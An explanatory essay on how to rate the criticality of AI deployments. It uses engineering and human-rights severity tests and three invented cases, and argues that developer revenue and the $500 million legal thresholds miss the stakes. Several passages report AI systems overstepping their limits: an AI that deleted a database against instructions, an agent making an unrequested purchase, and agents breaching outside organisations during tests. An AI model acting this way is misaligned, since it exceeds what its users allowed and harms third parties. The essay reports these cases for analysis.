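# How to tell how safety-critical an AI deployment is

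## What makes an AI deployment safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Engineers use the term for aircraft flight controls, railway signals and the software that sets the dose in a radiotherapy machine, and they hold these systems to a stricter standard than ordinary software. AI is now used in both kinds of system. The same language model can draft holiday advertisements and advise a sick caller whether to go to hospital, so regulators, buyers and insurers with limited time need a way to tell which uses are safety-critical.

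Whether an AI deployment is safety-critical depends on what happens to people when the system goes wrong. Revenue and revenue growth, the best-publicised facts about AI companies, don't measure this. Safety engineering is a useful starting point because it had a working definition of "safety-critical" long before language models existed.

### The engineering definition

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the standard that American military programmes follow when they look for hazards in equipment and software. It applies the term "safety-critical" to anything whose accident would be either Catastrophic or Critical in severity, and both words have fixed meanings. A Catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause a permanent partial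 disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Anything whose worst accident falls below that, such as an injury that costs someone a few days' work, is merely "safety-related". (GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists an amended edition of September 2023 as the current one.)

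Under this definition, a part is safety-critical because of what its failure could do, however rarely it fails. The Department of Defense defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation" leads directly to a Catastrophic or Critical accident. A medical advice line can therefore fail by giving wrong advice or by going out of service during an epidemic. The definition also covers safeguards, so if a hospital installs an AI filter to catch dangerous errors in another system's advice, the filter may itself be a safety-critical item, even though no patient interacts with it.

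The definition needs two changes to fit AI. First, it should include misuse. The Department's word for an accident, "mishap", covers only unintentional harm, but people can deliberately use a language model for fraud or sabotage. Second, it should drop the dollar thresholds, because the concern here is harm to people, and the thresholds class the loss of an expensive drone as Catastrophic even when nobody is near it. With these changes, an AI deployment is safety-critical if its failure, misuse or loss could seriously harm people. Its criticality is how much harm could follow, regardless of how likely that harm is.

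### Model, company and deployment

The engineering definition of "safety-critical" really applies only to a deployment, which is one AI system put to one use in one setting, though people also speak loosely of dangerous models and critical AI companies. A model is a trained piece of software, essentially a large file of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. A company develops models or sells access to them. The Department of Defense defines a "system" to include personnel, facilities, data and services along with the software, all performing a given function "within a stated environment", which a model on its own does not have.

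*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a deployment context as the combination of a use and an environment. Its example compares two AI systems in the same environment, the military. It counts the system in active use for targeting as a high-stakes deployment, but not the one that only scans and transliterates archive documents.

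Suppose, going slightly beyond their example, that the same model does both jobs. An error in the archive leaves a misspelt name in a catalogue, while an error in targeting can send a missile to the wrong building, even though the customer and perhaps the price per word are the same. The environment also matters when the use is the same. A system that transliterates names for historians does little damage when it errs, but one that transliterates names for a list of people to arrest can get the wrong person jailed. Stix and colleagues are concerned with a narrower danger, that of AI systems slipping out of human control, but the distinction applies to these other harms too.

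Companies are an even poorer guide than models, because one company may supply thousands of deployments of every kind. Even a small firm can pose high risks. The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) gives the example of a trader with fewer than ten staff whose risk profile is very high because it buys minerals from a conflict area where mining is linked to abuses. Size still matters a little, because a large enterprise has more activities and business relationships, which the guide says may create greater risks.

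Rating deployments one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts*, guidance for teams that build AI systems, gives the example of a project to nudge people's behaviour, which raises the prospect of mass manipulation when combined with many similar systems in the same sector. A single fault in a shared model can also surface in every deployment built on it, which is a good reason to track which model each deployment uses. Shared faults are not much of a reason to rate the model instead of each deployment, though, because a fault that is lethal in a targeting system may be trivial in an archive.

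### Three invented deployments

Three invented cases give the measures something to work on.

**Deployment A** is a marketing-copy platform. Businesses use it to draft advertisements and product descriptions.

**Deployment B** is a telephone triage line. Each day, 1,000 callers describe their symptoms, and it advises them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home.

In **Deployment C**, a welfare agency uses an AI model to suspend payments to some of its 400,000 claimants. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters and anyone can run it without paying or telling the developer. The agency runs it on its own servers, so AI companies may earn nothing from it.

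Deployment B clearly meets the engineering definition, since a caller having a heart attack may die if she is told to rest. It is hard to think of a similar case for Deployment A. A customer could use the platform to write dosage instructions for a medicine, but that would be a different use and therefore a different deployment. Deployment C is harder to classify, and requires a broader definition of harm than the one military engineers use.

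### What criticality leaves out

Criticality is easily confused with likelihood. The Department of Defense separates them by defining risk as a combination of severity and probability. Assessors place each hazard on a grid of severity against probability and read off a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A Catastrophic accident at the "Improbable" level, generally less than one chance in a million, counts as Medium risk, while a Marginal accident that happens frequently counts as Serious. A safety-critical item can therefore carry less risk than one that is only safety-related.

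If B gives dangerous advice in one call in a thousand, it does so about once a day. If its engineers reduce that to one call in a million, then at 1,000 calls a day it does so once in a little under three years. The risk has fallen a thousandfold, but a caller who gets the bad advice is in as much danger as before, so the deployment is just as critical. Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in high-stakes settings, but their consequences are worse. They also describe real failures that did limited harm. One AI system deleted an entire database after instructions not to modify the code, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A system that ignored instructions in the same way while working with a hospital's records could do much more harm.

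A criticality rating leaves out the probability of failure. It should come first because it shows where a careful estimate of the failure rate is worth making. Failure rates for AI systems are hard to estimate and can change with each new version of the model, while the stakes of a use tend to stay the same until somebody changes the use. But the rating treats a remote disaster the same as one that happens every week, so nobody should spend a safety budget on that basis alone.

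Capability, meaning what a model can do under good conditions, is another separate matter. Stix and colleagues treat capabilities as intrinsic to the AI system and distinguish them from three extrinsic factors: the deployment context, the "affordances" (the access and tools through which the system can affect the world) and the permissions that people give it. A system without access to email cannot send any, however well it writes. A very modest model can also be used in a very critical deployment, and the one in C might be small and several years old. Capability still matters for misuse, because the harm that a malicious stranger can do with a service open to the public depends partly on how capable the model is. A stronger model can therefore make an otherwise unchanged service more critical.

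The Department of Defense requires programmes to record an initial risk for each hazard, which stays fixed as a baseline, and a target risk, which the programme manager plans to reach through safeguards. Criticality should be based on the initial risk, not the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If safeguards could lower criticality, the best-protected deployments would look the least critical, and someone looking for savings could cite the low rating to justify removing the safeguards.

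Unlike other ways of reducing risk, redesign can create a different deployment. The Department ranks removing the hazard by design first and warnings, signs and training last, and programmes should avoid relying on those weakest measures alone against Catastrophic or Critical hazards. Training the welfare agency's staff to be careful with C may lower the risk, but the deployment stays the same. If the agency rebuilds C so that the model can only suggest cases to a caseworker, who decides each one, it has a different deployment, and someone should rate it again. It is not always this clear whether a change creates a different deployment.

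### From one definition to five questions

C might not be safety-critical under a literal reading of the military standard, because a suspended payment is not an injury. The Department of Defense does count monetary loss, but by that it means repairs, clean-up, the cost of injuries, and fines, not the rent that a family can no longer pay. The definition is too narrow if it excludes a system that can cut off the income of 400,000 people.

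Human rights practice uses a broader test. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, define the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The United Nations guide of 2012 defines scale as the gravity of the impact, scope as the number of people it affects or will affect, and irremediability as any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. Compensation counts only to the extent that it restores them to that position. An impact can be severe on any one of these criteria.

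The guide brings C into consideration because it lists social security as a recognised right and the system can affect an enormous number of people. Whether the harm can be undone depends largely on how quickly it is corrected. Paying arrears within a week may put a claimant back where she was, but paying them after she has been evicted will not. The guide makes the same point about unfairly dismissed workers, who are harder to reinstate if redress takes so long that they have moved away to look for other jobs. It also says that a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe impact lower priority, which fits well with the engineers' habit of judging severity separately from probability.

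The Principles do not transfer perfectly. They address businesses, and C's operator is a public agency with its own legal duties, although that matters little when the test is how badly people suffer. A bigger problem is that the United Nations treats severity as relative to the other impacts the same enterprise has identified. A company can use this to decide what to fix first, but it provides no common scale for comparing a triage line in one country with a welfare system in another.

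The Principles' vocabulary can also mislead, because "severity" covers all three parts and "scale" means gravity, where most readers would expect size. Giving each part its own name is clearer. *Severity*, in the narrow sense, is how bad the harm from one failure is for the people it reaches. The *affected population* is everyone a failure can harm, whether or not they use the system. The claimants in C, for example, may never know that the system exists. *Reversibility* is how fully and quickly those people can get back to their earlier position, and how much money and effort that takes.

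Two more questions come from engineering, and the first is who can intervene. The Department of Defense sorts software functions by their autonomy, their authority over the rest of the system and the backup available if they fail. Stix and colleagues include limited time to respond among the marks of a high-stakes setting. *Controllability* is the chance that someone notices a failure and prevents the harm in time. It is a fact about the setting, separate from the chance that the system fails in the first place.

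The other question is what depends on the system. US law, as Stix and colleagues quote it, defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy or public health. *Dependence* is likewise how much people or services lose if a system stops and nothing can replace it in time. If A goes down, its customers can write their own advertisements. If B goes down, the harm depends largely on whether callers have another number to ring. If C goes down, the claimants keep their money, as long as the agency uses it only to suspend payments, so C does very little harm by stopping even though it can do great harm by working badly.

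## What company revenue and growth measure, and what they miss

Revenue is the money a company takes in from customers before subtracting costs. News reports on AI companies often give it as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion. These figures don't directly measure how much now depends on AI.

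### The case for watching revenue

You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number* why Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, watches revenue closely. OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to make up most of the market for the most advanced models, had combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The total tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. You and Bye say it is extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue to even double it in a year.

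Revenue matters to You and Bye mainly because people pay for what is useful. Customers now pay these two companies almost $10 billion a month, and You and Bye take the growth as a sign that AI has become substantially more useful within months. Revenue also pays for more compute (the computing power that trains and runs models), which produces better AI, which brings in more revenue.

Revenue is also harder to fake than most other statistics about AI. A developer can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, without making it useful to anyone. To raise revenue, the developer has to persuade customers to pay, and most of them can stop paying next month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives a similar reason for collecting revenue and usage figures, which is that they track how AI is already affecting the world.

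You and Bye use revenue to judge how useful AI is and how fast its economic role is growing. They make no claim about which uses could hurt people. But a regulator could easily assume that the most useful AI is also the most safety-critical, and might then start with the companies that sell the most.

### From revenue to criticality

The argument would go roughly like this:

1. People pay for what they rely on.
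2. They pay more where more is at stake.
3. So when an AI company's revenue grows, more critical work depends on its systems.

Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were entirely true, because revenue can also grow through many new sales that each matter very little. If ten thousand more shops sign up to Deployment A, the marketing-copy platform, its developer earns more without putting anyone in more danger.

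The argument holds only if the mix of uses stays about the same as sales grow, or shifts towards critical ones. The mix may well be shifting. You and Bye suggest that revenue may have jumped in 2026 because coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely by themselves, became good enough in late 2025. But an agent can write code for a video game or for a hospital's prescription system, and its developer may charge the same for both. So even if coding agents are driving the growth, we can't tell from that how critical the new uses are.

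### Paying without relying, and relying without paying

People pay for many things they could easily do without. A shop may pay for A every month but barely depend on it, because the owner can write her own product descriptions, as she did two years ago.

Some revenue comes from customers who are only trying a product out. *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, by Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, describes AI start-ups whose customers experiment for a few months, use the product heavily while they build something, and then cut their spending or stop. The start-up's total revenue can still grow smoothly by 10–15% a month as long as new customers keep arriving. This warning is about young companies and applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have kept growing since 2023. Even so, a customer's first few months of payments are poor evidence that it would suffer if the service disappeared.

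People also rely on systems they don't pay for. Most ChatGPT users are on the free tier, and a free user who asks about chest pain may depend on the answer as much as any subscriber. Much paid software also needs open-source software that volunteers give away.

Even paying customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* mentions an estimate that the consumer surplus from AI is about ten times revenue, in a footnote about figures that it calls speculative. The ratio surely varies between uses, so we can't estimate the surplus from each one by multiplying its revenue by ten. A caller with no other source of medical advice at three in the morning gains far more from a triage line than a shop gains from a slogan.

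### Why prices don't follow the stakes

People sometimes pay more where more is at stake. A hospital, for example, may pay extra for testing, guaranteed service, or a supplier that accepts liability. But price also depends on cost and competition. A city can't survive without water, yet pays little for it because water is usually plentiful. Competition between developers can likewise make a model cheap, even for a customer who couldn't manage without it.

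A bigger problem is that the buyer and the people at risk are often different, and buyers decide what to pay based on their own benefit. In Deployment C, the welfare agency chooses the system and 400,000 claimants live with the results. The agency saves money whenever the system suspends a payment, even by mistake, so an error that costs a family its rent can appear as a saving in the agency's accounts. Lawsuits and fines shift some of that cost back to the agency, but only late, and only if claimants find out what happened and can afford to complain.

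The way developers charge further weakens the link between revenue and how safety-critical a deployment is. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, explain that developers typically quote a price per million tokens, where a token is roughly a fragment of a word, so the bill depends on which model the customer picks and how much text goes through it. Subscription revenue depends even less on what the customer does, since the same monthly fee covers a request for a limerick and a question about whether two medicines are safe together. When Epoch AI looked at OpenAI's projections in 2025, about 75% of the company's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

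Prices also fall quickly while the stakes stay the same. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price for a model of a given performance level on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, and after adjusting for this, the price of AI output fell by about 94% a year.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing meanwhile rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or roughly 2.4-fold a year. Because each dollar bought about 16 times as much output as the year before, the quantity of output that models produced for users grew about 39-fold a year. They caution that the adjustment for output per dollar relies on benchmark performance, which may not translate into economic value. If the adjustment is even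 roughly right, money is a poor measure of how much AI people use, even setting aside what they use it for.

### What A, B and C pay

The three invented deployments show how poorly a deployment's price can reflect its stakes. Suppose a developer charges $4 per million input tokens (the text that goes into the model) and $20 per million output tokens (the text that comes out), which are also invented prices.

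Deployment B, the telephone triage line, takes 1,000 calls a day. If each call uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, B uses 5 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens a day. The input costs $20 and the output $10, so B costs $30 a day, or 3 cents a call and $10,950 a year.

Deployment A serves many businesses and uses 1,000 times as many tokens, so the developer receives $10.95 million a year from it. Deployment C runs an open-weight model on the agency's servers, so the developer receives nothing from it.

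| Deployment | Input tokens a day | Output tokens a day | Paid to the developer each year | What a bad failure could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: marketing copy | 5 billion | 500 million | $10.95 million | Cost customers some sales |
| B: telephone triage | 5 million | 0.5 million | $10,950 | Kill a caller |
| C: welfare payments | Unknown to the developer | Unknown to the developer | Nothing | Cut off claimants' income |

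A brings in by far the most revenue but is the least critical. A different price would change the bills but not the ratio between A's and B's. If prices fell for a year at the rate Korinek and McKelvey found, and B's operator switched to the cheapest model of equal quality, B's yearly bill would drop below $700, but its callers would be in just as much danger from bad advice.

C would look unimportant by revenue even if the agency paid for the model. At B's price of 3 cents a case, checking all 400,000 claimants once a month would cost $144,000 a year, or about 1.3% of what A pays. The claimants would be in the same position whether the agency paid that or ran the free model.

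The example uses a thousandfold difference in tokens to make the point clear, and some critical deployments may be very large customers. But the gap has a real cause, because tokens measure the length of a text, and a critical message such as "call an ambulance" can be short. Studies of real usage can partly settle how often critical deployments are small customers.

Growth figures have the same weakness. The developer gains nearly $11 million a year if A doubles its business, but only $10,950 if B doubles its callers. B's entire bill is about a quarter of a millionth of a revenue run rate like OpenAI's, which is over $40 billion. A service like B could start up, spread to a hundred cities and then collapse without visibly changing the company's revenue chart.

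### Totals that nobody can divide

Regulators and other outsiders can't split a company's revenue by use with the figures they have. Semafor, a news outlet, complains that many of the most important metrics about OpenAI and Anthropic aren't public, including how many tokens each company generates in a day, how many of those tokens earn money, and the average price. With those numbers, someone could estimate how much use each dollar of revenue represents, but not what the use was for.

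AI developers may know more about their customers, but a subscriber can ask about anything, and many business customers build products for customers of their own. A developer may therefore know that a software firm bought tokens but not that the firm runs a triage line.

The revenue totals also aren't comparable with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic follow different accounting rules when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform (a company that rents out computing over the internet), according to You and Bye. OpenAI counts only the share that the platform passes on to it, while Anthropic counts everything the customer paid. If a hospital spends $100 through a platform that keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80 for the same work. This inflates Anthropic's total relative to OpenAI's by an amount that depends on how much each company sells through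 cloud platforms.

You and Bye also warn that the dates and amounts behind the reported run rates are uncertain enough that readers shouldn't take short-term growth calculations literally. These problems don't matter much to an investor who wants to know whether AI is growing quickly, since the trend is too steep for an accounting difference to hide. They matter more for comparing one company's importance with another's.

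### Use that earns nothing

Some AI use, such as C, doesn't appear in any developer's revenue. The agency still pays for servers and electricity, but that money goes to other companies.

This probably distorts comparisons between countries. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, and a clinic or police force that runs one on its own machines adds nothing to the developer's revenue. The 10% figure therefore probably understates how much Chinese models matter.

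A developer's own use of its models brings in no revenue either, and in 2026 it led to real intrusions. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reports on the attack in August. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

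A test is a deployment, and these tests reached organisations that had nothing to do with them. Nobody was buying the agents' work, so a regulator who used revenue to decide where to look wouldn't have looked there. The tests were part of developing products for sale, but revenue from a finished product arrives after the testing and doesn't measure how dangerous the testing was.

### The $500 million tests

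Three American states use revenue in laws about catastrophic AI risk, even though it is a poor measure of the stakes. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and took up the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The law sorts developers in two steps, according to its text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

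A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and whoever trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Frontier developers of any size must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from internal use. "Catastrophic risk" here means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one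 of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

Illinois uses the same revenue threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, gives the test in almost the same words as California's. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to *IL SB0315* on the legislation tracker LegiScan. The act also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

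New York's original RAISE Act, as the State Senate published it, defined a large developer by its spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect at the start of 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

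The switch changed which developers count as large. A start-up that has spent $200 million on training and has no customers yet could be a large developer under the old test but isn't under the new one, even though its model's capabilities are the same.

#### Is a small firm's model any safer?

The blog post *More on SB 53*, written while California's bill was still before the legislature, argues that a developer's revenue is irrelevant if lawmakers worry about what a powerful model can do, since a model "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post also notes that the test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024. If one of them trained a frontier model and never sold it, it would face the heavier duties, while a specialist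 AI firm with $400 million in sales would not.

The objection is right about risk. The same post fairly presents the usual reply, which is that the test measures who can afford to comply. Writing a risk framework, keeping it up to date and assessing every release takes staff and money. If every developer had to do this, the law might protect the largest companies by keeping newcomers out. Caputo (2025) describes a similar advantage of rules aimed at large AI companies, which is that they put the burden on those best able to bear it rather than on users.

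The texts of the laws support this reading. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition each year so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", and that provision doesn't mention the riskiest ones. New York makes large developers share the cost of running the office that oversees them, which is easier to justify if "large" means able to pay. California's legislature also acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need another law.

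A revenue threshold can also change without any change in how dangerous the models are. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The revenue line may roughly track danger for now, because training a frontier model is so expensive that the companies doing it tend to be rich. Some readers have taken it for a measure of danger, including Tran (2025), who writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that it puts the heaviest burdens on "the most powerful and potentially highest-risk players". But if nearly every company above the 10^26 compute threshold is rich, revenue adds little information about risk beyond what the threshold provides. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations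 on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, more small companies will probably cross it, and the revenue line will exempt more models that the legislature had reason to worry about.

The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, made a bigger mistake when it reported that the law covers AI models "that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue". The revenue test applies to the developer and its affiliates, so the law can cover a model that earns nothing. The error shows how easily a fact about a company can be mistaken for a fact about a model.

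The test also misses growth during the current year, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million last year could triple its revenue this year and still not face the heavier duties until January.

None of these laws would do much about B or C. A triage line that harms its callers one at a time won't injure 50 people in a single incident, and the welfare agency might be running a small, old model that is far below 10^26 operations. The laws are meant for rare catastrophes, so this isn't a failure, but it means that whether a company is above or below $500 million doesn't show how critical its customers' deployments are.

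### Regulating the company

Revenue thresholds are one way to regulate AI developers as organisations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This seems to directly challenge the view that criticality is a property of a deployment.

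There is a good case for their position. Some dangers arise inside a company before it sells anything, as the 2026 tests showed, so a rule may have no customer or released product to apply to. The same people also decide how carefully to test many different models, who can access the unreleased ones, and what happens when an employee raises a concern. SB 53 already regulates at the company level by requiring large developers to cover internal governance, cybersecurity and internal use in their frameworks.

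A rule that depends on individual models also has to identify the dangerous ones, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. Caputo argues that this measure is becoming less reliable. Regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from the scale of its initial training, but he sees increasing evidence that building models by scaling up initial training is coming to an end. A rule about companies is less affected by changes in how models are built.

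Company-based rules would do very little for the claimants in C, however, even if they made the developer's internal governance excellent. The developer gave the model away, perhaps years ago, and may never learn that a welfare agency uses it. Only the agency can add an appeals process or put a caseworker in charge of each decision.

I think the two approaches mostly answer different questions.

To decide whom to hold responsible, a regulator needs to find an organisation with the power and money to act, which for dangers inside a developer is clearly the developer. To find where a failure would hurt people most, it needs to look at how the AI is used. It could reasonably require the ten largest developers to file safety frameworks and still send its inspectors to a triage line that pays one of those developers $30 a day.

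### What revenue does indicate

Revenue remains a rough guide to how much people rely on AI in total. If OpenAI and Anthropic both shut down, customers who together pay almost $10 billion a month would lose something they value, and some would have no replacement ready. When a company's sales triple, it probably supplies more critical deployments, along with many more trivial ones. A sudden jump in sales is therefore a good reason to find out what the new customers are doing.

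Revenue also gives some idea of how concentrated the market is. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for well over half of a total that size, even allowing for differences in accounting. Many paid deployments must therefore share a few suppliers, so an outage or a faulty update at one company could affect many of them on the same day. Revenue figures show which suppliers to ask about critical deployments, but not which deployments are critical.

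Revenue and growth also indicate the resources at stake. A company with large revenues can pay for safety testing and compensate people it harms, if somebody makes it. It can also commit to enormous spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied about $1.3 trillion in spending within a decade, some of which would presumably come from revenue or borrowing against it. If revenue fell short, OpenAI would at least have to scale back its plans for new computing capacity.

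A supplier in financial trouble might also raise its prices, withdraw older models or close. That would be a nuisance for most of A's customers, but B's operator could lose the model behind its triage line, and callers would then need another number to ring.

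## How severe a single failure can be

Severity is how badly one failure harms the people it reaches, regardless of how many there are or how likely the failure is. Most systems can fail in many ways, so an assessor has to choose which failure to rate. Many errors by Deployment B, the telephone triage line, would only send a healthy person to the doctor, so averaging over all its errors would make B look mild. Safety engineers therefore usually rate the worst harm that a failure could credibly cause. They limit this to credible harms because almost any failure could kill someone with enough bad luck. A shopkeeper could crash her car while rushing to fix a bad advertisement from Deployment A, the marketing-copy platform, but that would take a second, unrelated accident. A caller having a heart attack could die just by following B's advice to rest.

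### How severity scales work

A severity scale is a short list of levels with a description, or anchor, for each. The Department of Defense's scale has four levels, from most to least severe: Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal and Negligible. Marginal covers an injury that causes at least one lost workday, moderate but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. Negligible covers anything smaller. An accident reaches a level if it has any one of the results listed for that level.

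The top level starts at a single death, so an accident that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills 300. This makes the rating unsuitable for planning that depends on the number of casualties, but it suits severity in the narrow sense of how bad the harm is for each person. The scale does count people when it separates Critical from Marginal injuries. Hospitalizing three people is Critical, while hospitalizing one person for a month is only Marginal if she recovers fully.

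These levels have changed little, if at all, since 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes in the 2023 amendment, and the severity levels aren't among them. The amendment mostly extends the standard to cover harm to civilians in military operations, including, where practicable, effects on the essential services they depend on. A full replacement may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition still needed approval in October 2024.

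Car engineers use a similar scale of injury classes, but medical regulators start from the patient's condition instead of the accident. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, sorts software into four categories based on how serious the condition is and what the software's output is for. Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

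| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. The Forum counts triage as driving clinical management, so B would be in Category III for a caller with a heart attack. That seems too low if no nurse or doctor checks the advice before the caller acts on it. Only the rows help in judging how badly the patient could be hurt, because the columns measure how much of the decision is left to the software.

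The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps officials assess AI systems. It covers eight kinds of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and barriers to public services, and describes five levels for each: insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe. It is much broader than the military scale and includes harms that Deployment C, the welfare system, could easily cause.

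It is less useful for judging severity in the narrow sense, because most of its levels rise with the number of people affected. Discrimination is rated minor when it affects "a small number of individuals" and severe when it reaches a broad part of the population. But a claimant who loses her income because of her ethnicity suffers the same wrong however many others are affected. The row for harm to people and businesses ranges from glitches with no real harm to "widespread, profound harm". It mentions neither death nor injury, so it is unclear how to rate the death of the caller in B.

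The table also has a row for the government's reputation, where a minister's loss of confidence in the agency counts as severe. An agency has good reasons to track that, but it shouldn't affect how an assessor rates harm to the public.

### Putting different harms on one scale

A scale that covers several kinds of harm has to set which injuries, financial losses and rights violations count as equally severe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had to make these comparisons for the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This one asked 272 experts about 24 broad risks from AI, such as fraud and loss of privacy. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

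The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, adapting earlier work, including a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. Four of the ten are enough to show the difficulty.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconveniences at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
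| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or more | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or mass surveillance |
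| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Loss of all rights for millions across continents | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The physical and financial columns imply a dollar value for a life, and that value varies by level. The Substantial level pairs one casualty with $1 million and 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of Severe pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The bottom of Catastrophic pairs the same number of deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death.

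Presumably nobody chose these prices for a life deliberately. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for Catastrophic at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This made the implied price of a life at the threshold ten times higher, although the reason for the change had nothing to do with the value of a life. The change also left a loss of $50 billion without a severity level.

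Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at a given level might not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong beside more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They needed a common scale to compare 24 risks, so they used the best one they could find and tested it on six experts.

#### What could justify an equivalence

The Department of Defense puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category. One justification is that both may deserve the strictest treatment, even if one is far worse. The category helps decide how much scrutiny a hazard gets and whether the people who will use the equipment must agree to the risk.

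Economists justify putting a monetary value on deaths by estimating what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or what extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. American agencies use such estimates to value a statistical life at roughly $10 million or more. This method works badly for harms that nobody buys or sells protection from, such as an unfair election.

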